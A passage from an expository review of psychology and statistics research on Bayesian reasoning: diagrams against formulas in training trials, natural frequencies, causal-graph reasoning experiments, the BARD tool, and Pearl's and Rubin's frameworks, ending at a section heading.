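The largest planned comparison was between the two trees. The double tree, which joins the two groups of positives, raised the share of correct answers from 32% to 51%. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler conclude that a diagram helps most when it makes the nested sets visible. Their 2017 experiment had supported the same conclusion, with people doing better with a unit square than with a tree.

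The double tree also contains the total number of positive tests, however, which the ordinary tree leaves the reader to add up. After the result with the list of counts, this is a serious rival explanation. The table has the total as well, and the unit square doesn't. Arranging four of the five diagrams by these two properties gives a rough way to separate them:

| | Total not given | Total given |
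|---|---|---|
| Groups joined by branches | Tree, 32% | Double tree, 51% |
| Groups side by side | Unit square, 57% | 2×2 table, 69% |

Moving from left to right adds 19 points in the top row and 12 in the bottom row. Moving from top to bottom adds 24 points on the left and 18 on the right. Both properties appear to matter, and the arrangement of the groups appears to matter at least as much as the total. These comparisons isolate each property less well than the planned ones, because the unit square is also drawn to scale and the double tree has more lines to follow. But the total can't explain why the unit square did so much better than the tree, since neither gives it.

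Böcherer-Linder and Eichler respond to the objection about totals by saying that nearly all the students could read off or add up simple numbers from whichever diagram they had, so they are unlikely to have failed because of the addition. A total can still help by drawing attention to a group that the solver would not have thought of.

These results support what Larkin and Simon's theory implies about location, since the two groups of positives are next to each other in a table or a unit square but not in a tree. In the Bavarian experiment, pupils did as well with the tree as with the table, perhaps because they could also take the numbers from the text.

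### Evolved counting or visible sets

Psychologists agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that the mind evolved to work with counts of cases met one at a time, because people learned about risks that way for most of human history, and that it handles percentages badly because they are a recent invention. Brase extended this explanation to pictures, arguing that separate, countable figures engage the same ability.

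The rival account holds that natural frequencies help because they show which groups lie inside which others, and that anything else that makes the nested sets visible should help too, even without counts. Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman combined this with the theory that people have two ways of thinking. In their view, percentages prompt a quick judgement by association, in which people easily overlook the base rate, while a clear set structure prompts slower reasoning by rules.

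Many experiments, such as those showing that natural frequencies help, can't decide between the nested-sets and evolutionary accounts because both predict the result. Normalised figures, such as 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer, don't separate the accounts either. They are counts that hide the nesting, so the nested-sets account doesn't predict that they help. Neither does the evolutionary account, because nobody would collect such figures by meeting cases one at a time.

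Presenting percentages with visible nesting is a better test, because only the nested-sets account predicts that it will help. In Sloman's experiment, an Euler diagram raised the share of correct answers to a problem in probabilities from 20% to 48%, and Micallef and colleagues report that a text spelling out the set relations did about as well. These results favour the nested-sets account, but each group had only 25 people. In the larger Bavarian experiment, trees and tables with probabilities raised the share from 2% to 6%. Pupils did far better with tables of counts than with tables of joint probabilities, although both show the same part-whole relations, which suggests that nesting is not all that matters.

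When every version uses natural frequencies, people do much worse with a tree than with a table of the same counts, and they find numbers harder to use when they are scattered. The nested-sets account predicts both results, while the evolutionary account gives no reason to expect either. The icon array's small advantage over the unit square fits Brase's idea better, but making the icons look more like the things they represent has not helped in earlier studies.

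The dispute also concerns individual differences. Bancilhon and colleagues cite experiments by Lesage and others in which performance depended on people's available mental resources, whatever the format. If natural frequencies engaged a specialised, automatic ability, one might expect them to help people with poor working memory as much as anyone. A defender of the evolutionary account can answer that reading a paragraph and keeping track of its numbers takes effort, even if the mind is well adapted to what the numbers represent. That account is about counts people build up from experience, whereas these experiments all supply finished totals on a page or screen.

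Of the two accounts, nested sets explains more of the results with diagrams, including the largest difference among the five diagrams that Böcherer-Linder and Eichler compared. But it doesn't explain why a table of probabilities is so much harder to use than a table of counts. An experiment could settle this by giving one group counts and the other probabilities in the same kind of table, with every total filled in, and asking both groups for two numbers instead of a percentage, so that only the format of the numbers differed.

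## Training trials: teaching the formula against teaching a diagram

In a training trial, researchers teach people a method and then set new problems without the teaching materials, sometimes again several weeks later. Teaching Bayes' rule to one group and a diagram to another is the most direct way to compare algebra with pictures. It also tests more than giving people a finished table, which shows whether they can read it but not whether they would think to draw one or could draw it correctly. Doctors would usually have to draw their own, because test reports tend to give percentages without a picture.

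### What formula learners forget

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published a trial of three computer tutorials in 2001 (summarised in Starns, Cohen and colleagues, 2021, *Strategies for Using a Spatial Method to Promote Active Learning of Probability*). One group learned to put the percentages from a problem straight into Bayes' rule. The other two learned to turn the percentages into counts, which one group marked on an icon array and the other wrote in a tree. All three groups improved, but the two that used counts retained more of what they had learned when tested again weeks or months later.

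To solve the mammography problem, a formula learner has to remember that 0.80 × 0.01 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and that the denominator's other term uses 0.99, which the problem doesn't state. A tree learner who forgets a step can often work it out again by asking how many of the 10,000 women have cancer and how many of those test positive. This may be why learners forget the formula sooner, though the trial did not test that explanation.

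Starns and colleagues also describe a classroom trial by Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage (2002). Months later, students who had learned to convert percentages into counts and fill in tables and trees did clearly better than students who had learned the formula.

In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio (2003) taught each of 113 students one of four methods: Bayes' rule, a 2×2 table, a grid of counts or a tree of counts. Each group had written instructions, a demonstration on a mammogram problem and time for questions. The four groups did equally well on new problems immediately afterwards. Four weeks later, the formula group solved fewer problems than any of the others and understood the reasoning less well, a difference that would have gone unseen without the later test. But the groups had only about 28 students each, so the first test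 could have missed a moderate difference.

Results from other trials differ on how much the method matters. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, cite a trial by Wassner in which diagrams with counts had a large advantage over a course in probabilities, and a trial by Sirota and others in which they had no advantage.

In the trials by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, and Ruscio, all the diagram groups also learned to replace percentages with counts, while the formula groups kept the percentages. Counts help even people who have had no lesson and see no diagram, so the conversion alone might explain the diagram groups' advantage. Separating the effects of counts and diagrams requires a course that teaches only one of them.

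### The same counts with three aids

In *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026) kept the number format constant. They met 66 students of psychology or mathematics teaching individually by video call. Each student first tried one problem without help, then received step-by-step prompts to construct a 2×2 table and turn it into a unit square. Sixty-four students managed to construct the table and 58 the square. A short video then connected the text, both drawings and Bayes' rule, showing corresponding numbers in the same colour.

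Each student then solved six new problems, two with a table, two with a unit square and two with the formula. All six gave natural frequencies and asked for the answer in the same form, so number format did not differ between the aids. Each problem was worth up to three points, one for each of the two numbers in the final fraction and one for combining them correctly. After each problem, students rated two statements from 1 to 5.

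| | Formula | 2×2 table | Unit square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 6 | 4.28 | 5.46 | 5.48 |
| "It was exhausting" | 3.76 | 2.59 | 2.71 |
| "I exerted myself" | 4.21 | 3.76 | 3.79 |

Students scored significantly higher with either drawing than with the formula, and the two drawings did not differ significantly. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in scores associated with the choice of aid after setting aside general differences between students. Compared with the formula, it was 0.19 for the table and 0.32 for the square, both large by the usual standards. The advantage in points is less certain, because the averages differ by about 1.2 points but the statistical comparisons give 1.4 for the table and 1.8 for the square. Sirock and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

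The ratings measure cognitive load, the demand on a person's limited mental resources. "It was exhausting" is meant to measure passive load, which the task imposes, and "I exerted myself" is meant to measure active load, the effort a person chooses to make. Before the study, Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2023) registered the prediction that drawings would reduce passive load and so free students to make more effort. Passive load did fall, with an effect size of 0.49 across the three aids. But students reported the most effort with the formula, perhaps because they were trying to make up for its difficulty.

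These results show that the drawings were easier to use after a lesson that gave them more attention. Students had drawn the table and the square themselves but had only watched an explanation of the formula. If they were taught Bayes' rule in its usual form, they also had to convert the counts back into probabilities before using it, so presenting the numbers as counts may have favored the drawings. But students drew their own 2×2 table in 28 of the 132 formula problems, which probably raised the formula scores.

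The order of the problems is also unclear. Sirock and colleagues write that they randomised it, but their outline of the procedure puts the formula last for everyone. If it did come last, students could have been more tired by then, but also more practised. There was no later test, so the study can't show whether the formula is easier to forget.

### Counts without a picture, and a picture without counts

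Steib and colleagues ran a larger trial with a follow-up after about eight weeks. They randomly assigned 255 law students and 260 medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average. All the test problems gave percentages without a picture and asked for a percentage. An answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the right one. Payment depended on taking the last test, and all 515 students took it.

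One course taught students to convert the percentages into natural frequencies and divide, without drawing anything. A second taught the same conversion with a double tree, and a third taught it with a unit square. The fourth used the probability tree found in German schoolbooks, with percentages on the branches. Its students learned to multiply along each path, add the joint probabilities they needed and divide, without using counts.

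The statistical model assumes that all five groups started at the same level. For a student with an average school mathematics grade, it gives these shares of correct answers:

| Course | Before | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Unit square with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| Counts, no picture | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Probability tree, no counts | 15% | 58% | 38% |
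| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

Students without a course improved by about 10 points, probably through practice, since two of the problems appeared in every test. Students who took the course in counts alone improved by 41 points immediately but only 19 after eight weeks, which is 9 more than students without a course. The double tree added 16 points to the immediate gain and 23 to the later one. The unit square added no significant gain at either time.

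No group learned Bayes' rule as a formula without a picture, so the trial doesn't compare algebra with diagrams directly. It does fill three of the four places in a comparison of trees and counts. The figures are for the test after eight weeks:

| | No picture | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 34% | 57% (double tree) |
| Percentages | Not tested | 38% (probability tree) |

The top row is the best evidence that drawing can help beyond the switch from percentages to counts, because both groups learned to use counts. The second column suggests that a tree with counts can also work better than one with percentages, although the double tree also has more branches. A formula course would fill the empty cell. Until someone tests it alongside the other courses, it will be unclear how much of the formula's disadvantage in the earlier trials came from its percentages.

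After half an hour's teaching, students who had learned the probability tree with percentages did at least as well as those who had learned only counts. This was surprising because, among the untrained Bavarian pupils, far fewer had found the right answer with a tree or table of percentages than with counts and no diagram. The result fits Larkin and Simon's argument that a diagram helps little until its reader has rules for using it. Steib and colleagues also took care to give the school method a fair chance, with help from experienced teachers.

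The wrong answers are more evidence that pictures can help without counts. Immediately after the lesson, answering with the test's true-positive rate had become less common in all three groups that had learned to draw, including the one that used only percentages. In the group that had learned only counts, this mistake had declined only about as much as in the group without a course. Counts alone therefore do not seem to stop people from confusing P(T | C) with P(C | T).

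### Remembering how to draw

Untrained students had done slightly better with a finished unit square than with a finished double tree. In Steib and colleagues' trial they had to draw the diagram themselves, and the unit square lost its advantage. The students' notes show how many drew the diagram they had learned:

| Diagram taught | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability tree | 86% | 78% |
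| Double tree with counts | 79% | 50% |
| Unit square | 58% | 22% |

Another 10% of the double-tree group drew that diagram with percentages at the follow-up. The probability tree was familiar from school, and most students could still draw it after eight weeks, but their share of correct answers had fallen by about 20 percentage points. Remembering the drawing is not enough if students have forgotten which paths to add. A double tree has a node for all the positive tests, which serves as a reminder.

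Steib and colleagues suggest two reasons why the unit square was hard to use. Students had to divide it to scale using percentages before converting them to counts, and many problems had base rates too small to draw to scale. An earlier paper-based course by Eichler and others had students use counts while constructing the square and avoided such small base rates. Scores in that course rose from about 10% to between 80% and 90%. The poor result in the computer course may therefore be due to the lesson and the problems as much as to the diagram.

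People also draw without being told to. In *Use of External Visual Representations in Probability Problem Solving*, Corter and Zahner (2007) interviewed 26 graduate students who were taking an introductory statistics course that included Bayes' rule. The students thought aloud while solving eight probability problems on paper. At least once, 22 drew a picture of the situation, such as a spinner, and 14 drew a tree. Only two used a table, and only one used a Venn diagram.

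On the two conditional probability problems, students usually just rearranged the given numbers on the page, lining up those that seemed to belong together. They drew a tree in 21% of solutions. A quarter of the solutions with a tree were correct, the same share as among all solutions to these problems. The harder problem required Bayes' rule, and only 8% of the students solved it.

A simpler problem shows the kind of mistake a drawing might prevent. Mary takes two of her ten books at random, and students have to find the probability that they are *Little Women* and *War and Peace*. Many students multiplied 1/10 by 1/9 and answered 1/90, but this covers only one of the two orders in which she could pick the books. The correct answer is 1/45. A list or tree of the possible picks would show both orders. Across this problem and a similar one, three of the five solutions with a tree were correct,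 compared with 29% of all solutions.

We can't tell from Corter and Zahner's success rates whether drawing helped or hurt, because five solutions are very few and the students chose when to draw. Some may have known which diagram to use because they already understood the problem, while others may have drawn something because they were stuck.

A lesson can change what people draw, at least for a while. On the first problem in Sirock and colleagues' study, nine students drew a tree and one drew a 2×2 table. After the lesson, when students had only the formula and chose to draw something, they drew the table. None of them drew a unit square instead of the aid supplied, although most had just constructed one. Sirock and colleagues suggest that the square was less familiar and that students may have worried about getting its proportions exactly right.

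### Stronger and weaker mathematicians

Steib and colleagues used students' final school mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 15, to see who gained most. Before training, a grade one standard deviation above average went with about 5 more percentage points of correct answers. The model also gives the extra improvement that went with such a grade:

| Course | Extra gain straight after | Extra gain eight weeks later |
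|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 0 points | 9 points |
| Unit square with counts | 10 points | 8 points |
| Counts, no picture | 6 points | 6 points |
| Probability tree, no counts | 7 points | 9 points |

Immediately after training, the double tree helped weaker and stronger students equally, while the unit square helped stronger students more. This difference between the two courses was statistically significant, but it had disappeared eight weeks later, when stronger students had the larger gains with both. Steib and colleagues' conclusion that the double tree suits all levels of attainment therefore applies only to the immediate test.

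The law students did better with the unit square than with counts alone, while the medical students did worse, even though the law students had lower average grades (9.7 against 12.7). This complicates the idea that the unit square suits people who are good at mathematics. The problems may explain the difference, since the law problems included base rates of 41%, 42% and 50%, which are easy to draw to scale, while no medical problem had a base rate above 6%.

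In Sirock and colleagues' study, the effect of the aid also depended on students' prior knowledge and their skill with numbers, though each interaction accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. Verbal and figural reasoning made no significant difference to the aid's effect.

### From a drawing to the formula

A teacher can teach both a diagram and the formula. Starns and colleagues teach students to draw bars and then challenge them to discover the equations. The method comes from a participant in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's research who imagined cutting up a wooden beam.

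In one of their examples, the police are looking for a witness who drives a pickup truck. Ten per cent of residents live in a rural community, and 45% of them drive pickups. Of the other 90%, 10% do. The student draws one bar of length 10 and another of length 90, then fills in 45% of the short bar and 10% of the long one. The filled parts have lengths of 4.5 and 9. The witness is therefore twice as likely to live outside the rural community as in it, so the probability that the witness lives in the rural community is one third.

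Each step corresponds to a piece of algebra. Filling in part of a bar means multiplying, and comparing the filled parts means dividing:

0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045

0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090

0.090 / 0.045 = 2

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The bars represent percentages throughout, so natural frequencies can't explain any benefit from drawing them. Starns and colleagues report that undergraduates in four earlier laboratory experiments improved greatly on Bayesian problems after a six-minute video about the method.

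In a class that tried the equation challenge, more than 80% of the small groups succeeded, but one good student could have supplied a group's answer, so students were then tested individually. In the second of two exercises, 76% multiplied correctly to find the joint probabilities, 86% divided correctly to find the odds, and 69% did both. Many students can evidently get from the drawing to the algebra, though separate questions about each joint probability and the final ratio can guide them through the steps. The figures also don't show that bars are a better starting point than a table or a tree.

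In *The Effect of Visualization on Students' Understanding of Probability Concepts*, Vargas, Starns and colleagues (2025) compared students taught with and without the bars in a college course on statistics in psychology. Those taught with the bars gave more accurate answers in a long-term test, but they had also been more accurate "before training". If this means before any of the teaching, the groups differed from the start, and the later advantage may partly reflect that difference. Students who described themselves as poor with numbers or anxious about mathematics did better when they learned with the bars, so the benefit was not limited to those already comfortable with algebra.

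### Problems of a different kind

The case for algebra rests partly on problems that go beyond one hypothesis and one test. Steib and colleagues included what they called transfer problems, but these kept the same structure and changed only the story, giving law students a medical one and medical students a legal one. The results therefore don't establish whether someone who has learned a double tree could handle two tests or an unspecified base rate.

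Büchter, Eichler and colleagues (2022) describe in *How to Train Novices in Bayesian Reasoning* how they developed training courses for medical and law students. Besides calculation, they count two skills as part of Bayesian reasoning: judging how the answer changes when, for example, the base rate changes, and explaining the result to someone else. Steib and colleagues' materials covered both skills, but they compared the five groups only on the calculation. A formula with a letter for the base rate might be better for judging such changes, and a tree of counts might be better for explaining the answer to a patient.

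Cheng (2009), in *Probably Good Diagrams for Learning*, designed a diagram for a much wider range of problems. A probability space diagram represents all possible outcomes of a trial as a line divided into segments, and the length of each segment is the probability of that outcome. If a second trial follows, another line underneath divides each segment again. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the player throws a die after heads or tosses a fair coin after tails. The 0.6 segment splits into six parts of 0.1, and the 0.4 segment splits into two parts of 0.2. The probability of getting either heads and then a two, or tails twice, is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

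In one of Cheng's test problems, each odd number on a die is twice as likely as each even number, and the student has to find the probability of rolling a 4 or a 6. In algebra, the student calls the probability of each even number x and that of each odd number 2x, and has to remember that all six add up to 1. This gives 9x = 1, and the answer is 2/9. In the diagram, the student draws a line made of three segments of length 2 and three of length 1. The line is nine units long, and the 4 and the 6 take up two of them, so the answer is again 2/9. The student doesn't have to remember that the probabilities add up to 1, because the whole line represents a probability of 1.

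Cheng analysed the usual textbook method for this problem and counted 12 decisions, many of them about what type of problem it is and which law to use. Like Larkin and Simon's count of items searched, this figure comes from a model of the task, not from watching students. In Cheng's experiment, people learned probability better with the new diagrams than with the conventional approach, which uses Venn diagrams, trees and tables as well as equations. Part of the benefit may therefore come from using one consistent system of diagrams instead of having to choose among several notations.

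## Experiments on reading graphs of dependence

A Bayes net mainly represents claims about independence, whereas a tree or table contains the numbers a reader needs. In the chain X → Y → Z, for example, someone who knows Y should ignore X when judging Z. Psychologists have tested whether people who know the causal relationships reason this way, usually without teaching them a rule such as d-separation.

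### An effect with two possible causes

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, gave 51 students at the University of Chicago both a causal graph and data that fitted it. In one version of the task, water absorption and fructose absorption both affect protein absorption. Arrows on the screen pointed from the two causes to the effect, and the students had to assume that no other variables mattered. They then saw the results for 32 people, one person at a time:

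| Water | Fructose | People with high protein | People with low protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6 | 2 |
| High | Low | 4 | 4 |
| Low | High | 4 | 4 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 8 |

Now suppose that 20 new people all have high protein absorption and low fructose absorption. How many of them have high water absorption?

The answer is all 20, because something other than fructose must have raised their protein absorption. This matches the data, in which all four people with this combination had high water absorption. The students' average answer was 69%, or about 14 people.

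They answered two related questions as well, one about people with high fructose absorption and one about people whose fructose absorption was unknown:

| Known, besides high protein | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fructose is high | 60% | 70% |
| Nothing about fructose | 71% | 59% |
| Fructose is low | 100% | 69% |

The correct answers in the first and last rows differ by 40 percentage points, but the students' answers hardly differ. Some of the shortfall in the last row may not come from faulty reasoning. Nobody can answer more than 20 out of 20, so every error lowers the average, and a cautious student might not trust a pattern based on four people. However, the students also thought high water absorption more likely when they knew fructose was high than when they knew nothing about fructose, although a second cause should make the first less necessary. In another version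 with stronger causes, people adjusted more, but still too little.

The students did get one independence right. When they didn't know the protein level, they gave almost the same answer for people with high fructose (52%) as for people with low fructose (51%). The correct answer was 50% in both cases.

### Chains and forks

The same students also learned a chain and a fork. In both, the probability that X is high is 75% if Y is high, whatever the value of Z. With the chain, the students' average answer was 78% if Z was also high and 59% if Z was low. With the fork, the answers were 77% and 65%. Psychologists call the error of letting Z affect the answer a Markov violation.

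Of the 51 students, 44 leaned in this direction. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found a "small but tenacious" tendency of the same kind in five experiments, but about a quarter of his participants made 60% of the errors. He also found that people often failed to lower their estimate of the probability of one cause when another was present.

Perhaps people don't believe that the graph is complete. In an earlier task from Rehder's *Human Deviations from Normative Causal Reasoning* (2006), participants learned that high interest rates cause both small trade deficits and low retirement savings. They then compared two economies with high interest rates, one of which was also known to have a small trade deficit. The two are equally likely to have low retirement savings, but participants favoured the one with the small deficit.

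Asking people to justify their choices slightly increased their errors. Rehder suggests that the extra time let them think of further connections, such as a direct link between trade deficits and savings. Someone who believes in that link is reasoning correctly from a different graph. The data in Rottman and Hastie's experiment gave people only weak evidence against such links. In the chain, X was high for 9 of the 12 people with Y and Z both high, and for 3 of the 4 with Y high and Z low. These proportions are equal, but four people are too few to rule out an extra link.

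Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, tests another explanation, which is that people imagine a small number of possible states of the system, starting with those that seem typical, such as all variables present or all absent. If they stop after a dozen or so, the typical states count too heavily, and the variables seem to go together more than they should.

In the new experiment, 112 students read about a cause X with two effects, each of which affected Z. The two effects are independent when X is known and Z is not. When every cause made its effect more likely, students' estimates for one effect were 9.6 points higher if the other was present. When one of the two effects made Z less likely, the difference was only 2.5 points and not statistically significant. No state of the four variables fits all the causal statements in the second version, so the theory predicts no typical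 state to start from.

Both versions have the same arrows and the same independences, so the difference must come from something the bare graph doesn't show. The theory predicted this result, while a general tendency to add links doesn't obviously explain it. But the theory also suggests that people in a hurry should imagine fewer states and make larger errors. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports no significant effect of deadlines on the violations, and Rehder's 2014 experiments found none either.

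### A cause for the false alarms

The mammography problem doesn't explain why women without cancer sometimes test positive. Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) argued that people neglect the base rate partly because they can't fit an unexplained false-positive rate into their causal model of the problem. McNair and Feeney (2014), in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, describe how they tested this.

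In the second experiment, both groups read that 1% of women had cancer and that 80% of those women tested positive. One group also read that 15% of women without cancer tested positive. The other read that 30% of women had a benign cyst and that half of these tested positive, which also comes to 15%. In both versions, the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is about 5%. Roughly 15% of people answered correctly with the standard text and 45% with the text that mentioned cysts. In a simpler first experiment, the share of correct answers rose from about 25% to 45%.

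The manipulation was entirely verbal. It tests whether knowing a causal structure helps, and nobody saw a graph of that structure.

The version with cysts also supplied four numbers instead of three, so the explanation was not the only difference between the two versions. McNair and Feeney therefore gave both groups the same false-positive figure and told only one group that cysts were the cause. In their first experiment, 64 people solved such problems while doing a memory task. The explanation did not increase the number of correct answers, though there was some evidence that fewer people neglected the base rate. In two further experiments without the memory task, the explanation did improve answers, but fewer people were correct than in Krynski and Tenenbaum's study. McNair and Feeney suggest that their participants and Krynski and Tenenbaum's may have differed in their ability to reason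 with statistics.

Thinking in causes can also lead to the wrong formula. Someone might divide the positive tests due to cancer by the sum of those due to cancer and those due to cysts:

P(C) × P(T | C) / [P(C) × P(T | C) + P(cyst) × P(T | cyst)]

McNair and Feeney point out that this calculation agrees with Bayes' rule only when the base rate is very low. If 20% of women had cancer and the other rates stayed the same, it would give 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.15), or 52%. Bayes' rule applies the 15% only to the 80% of women without cancer, which gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or 57%.

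Explaining what causes false positives may help more when a woman has several tests, because a lasting cause, such as a cyst, makes a second positive result weaker evidence of cancer. Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues (*The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty*, 2014) found that people's estimates changed less over repeated observations when false positives had a causal explanation. A lasting cause should shift their reasoning in this direction.

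### The same causal model as text and as a drawing

Everyone in Rottman and Hastie's experiment saw the arrows, so it can't show whether the arrows helped. Mason (2013), in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, made the missing comparison, though for a simpler skill than judging probabilities. He gave 160 people recruited online a model with six variables and ten causal links, either as a drawing or as a list of statements such as "R affects H". The variables were either letters or real quantities, such as smoking and physical activity. Participants had to find the paths from one variable to another, list a variable's causes and effects, and explain a correlation. The average scores, out of four, were:

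| | List of statements | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1.73 | 2.64 |
| Real variables | 1.62 | 1.54 |

The drawing helped only when the variables were letters. This may be partly because many people with a drawing of real variables gave causes when asked for effects, but leaving out that question did not change the main results. The comparison may also understate the benefit of drawings, because 16 of the 79 people with a list drew their own diagram.

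Drawings helped when people followed arrows forwards to find effects or backwards to find causes. On the last task, which asked why two variables might be correlated, people with drawings did no better than people with lists. This task is the closest to d-separation because a full answer has to include common causes, and a path through a common cause goes against one arrow and then along another.

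In a second study, with 177 people, the average score was 2.61 for a drawing with arrows but only 0.33 when the word "affects" replaced each arrowhead. Many people who saw the drawing with words seem to have read its links as running in both directions, although "C affects R" has only one meaning. People given lists scored about 2, and replacing the word with an arrow in the list made little difference.

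In these studies, people read an unfamiliar graph after a short introduction. Mason noted in 2013 that only a few studies had tested causal diagrams, and that in several of them the people given text received less information than those given diagrams. In one fairer comparison, McCrudden and others found that a plain list of causal steps worked about as well as a diagram for a simple chain. Similarly, a list of counts had worked about as well as pictures in the mammography problem.

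None of the experiments in this section taught people the d-separation test and then checked whether they could apply it to new graphs, so they don't show whether the violations would persist after a good lesson. Larkin and Simon's theory predicts that a lesson would help, because a reader who doesn't know the rules for blocked paths can infer little from a missing arrow. A trial could teach one group the d-separation test and another the algebraic rules for independence, then give both groups the same questions several weeks later.

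### Bayes nets with a computer to do the sums

BARD is a program in which people build their own Bayes nets. Users list the variables, connect them with arrows, fill in the probabilities and then set a variable to a known value to see how the others change. A team at Monash University in Australia adapted commercial software to make BARD for US intelligence analysts. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) say in *Individuals vs. BARD* that these analysts typically work alone without special analytic tools.

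*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of BARD for individuals on 59 people. Participants had up to two and a half hours for each of three long problems, which involved unreliable sources, conflicting evidence and explaining away. One group used BARD, and the other wrote answers in a blank Word document after general training in probabilistic reasoning. Independent raters marked the reports.

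| | BARD | Word document |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the questions asked | 48% | 20% |
| All marks, including explanations | 48% | 32% |

The difference is large, but several things could have produced it. The BARD group had three and a half hours of training, while the other group had an hour and a half. People joined a group according to the dates they signed up for, which is weaker than random assignment. The raters didn't know the hypotheses, but the two groups' reports used different templates.

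The software also did the arithmetic. Cruz and colleagues illustrate Bayes nets with a journey on which traffic has a 40% probability and rain 80%. Traffic causes a delay 90% of the time and rain 60% of the time, independently of each other, and nothing else causes one. A graph with arrows from traffic and rain to delay shows that the two causes become dependent once the traveller knows she is late. It can't show by how much. The probability of a delay is

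1 − (1 − 0.40 × 0.90) × (1 − 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.667

The probability of traffic rises from 40% to 57% when she learns of the delay, then falls to 52% when she learns that it is raining. Someone can draw the right graph and still get these numbers wrong. BARD calculates them for anyone who has entered the right graph and probabilities.

The marks suggest that the program's calculations mattered. BARD users had a 28-point advantage on the questions but only 16 points overall, so their advantage on the remaining marks, for explanations and background, was smaller than 16 points. If the graph had mainly helped people understand the problems, one might have expected a larger gain there. Separating the effect of the graph from that of the calculations would require one group that draws the graph on paper and calculates by hand, and another that gets the same calculations from a program without seeing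 a graph. The trial had neither group. It shows that beginners can use the whole package after a few hours, which is useful to an organisation choosing software, but it is weak evidence about the effect of drawing the graph.

### Finding the structure from a display of samples

Readers can also infer dependences from plots of the quantities. In *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022) used a grid of scatter plots of samples from a model, with one plot for each pair of variables. Thirteen people saw a fixed grid. Another thirteen could condition on a variable by drawing a box around part of its range, and the display then showed how the other variables were distributed among only those samples. If another variable's distribution stays the same wherever the box is drawn, the two variables are independent.

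The boxes helped most with unfamiliar models. In one, a variable was unrelated to the outcome, but its samples thinned out towards one end, so the scatter plot formed a cone that looked like a relationship. People with the boxes were better at recognising that there was none. They were also better at identifying a structure in which one variable controlled the average of a second, and the second affected the outcome. On more familiar models, the boxes made little difference to accuracy.

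People with the boxes took longer on the simplest questions and were generally more confident. On one question they were much more confident without being more accurate. These patterns are tentative because each group had only 13 people, and Taka and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on how visualisations affect people's understanding of a model's structure. Even so, the result is more encouraging than those of Mosca and colleagues' experiments with interactive icon arrays, perhaps because the boxes do a step of the reasoning for people, while hiding icons only removes clutter.

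## Causal graphs and equations in statistical practice

In most experiments on causal reasoning, the experimenter supplies the causal model, but medical researchers and economists have to work out their own. They often need to estimate an effect without running an experiment, and the estimate depends on which other variables they account for. They can state their assumptions about those variables as a graph or as equations, and leading statisticians disagree about which is safer.

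### Potential outcomes and missing arrows

Suppose doctors give a drug to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and to 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. With the drug, 30% of the severe cases and 90% of the mild cases recover. Without it, the rates are 20% and 80%. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, yet only 42 of the 100 treated patients recover, compared with 68 of the 100 untreated. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. A researcher who adjusts for severity compares patients who are equally ill and then averages the results, which gives the correct 10 points.

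The potential-outcomes approach describes what would happen to each patient under each treatment. Y(1) is her outcome with the drug and Y(0) her outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, so the statistician Donald Rubin treats the other one as missing data. Jerzy Neyman had used such notation for randomised experiments, and Rubin extended it to observational studies in the 1970s, as he told Li and Mealli (2014), in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin*. If T records who gets the drug and S is severity, adjusting for S works when

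{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥⊥ T | S

This condition, called ignorability, means that among equally ill patients, whether a patient got the drug is unrelated to how that patient would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this, but in any other study the researcher has to argue for it.

In a causal graph of the same situation, arrows run from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery, and from the drug to recovery. The main assumption is that no other variable has arrows leading to both the drug and recovery. Erasing the arrows into the drug represents an experiment that assigns the drug. The d-separation test shows whether adjusting for severity blocks every path that could make the drug and recovery dependent for reasons other than the drug's effect.

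Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, argues that researchers can judge whether an arrow is missing but can't reliably judge ignorability. In Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, his example is that wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease. In a graph, two arrows are missing. In potential outcomes, with M for seat-belt use, T for smoking and Y for disease, the claim becomes

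T(m) = T and Y(m, t) = Y(t)

and assumptions about the causes of seat-belt use need further expressions. Pearl thinks these formulas are so remote from how scientists talk that Rubin's followers have stopped trying to represent such knowledge. He had not found a single article that used Rubin's model of how people come to be treated to determine whether ignorability holds.

Pearl accepts that the two frameworks are mathematically equivalent, so he is claiming what Larkin and Simon call a computational difference. He bases this claim on his reading of the literature rather than on an experiment. Participants in laboratory experiments often ignored an independence that a graph implied, but those experiments tested whether people can reason from a missing arrow, not whether they can tell that the arrow should be missing.

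### The seat-belt dispute

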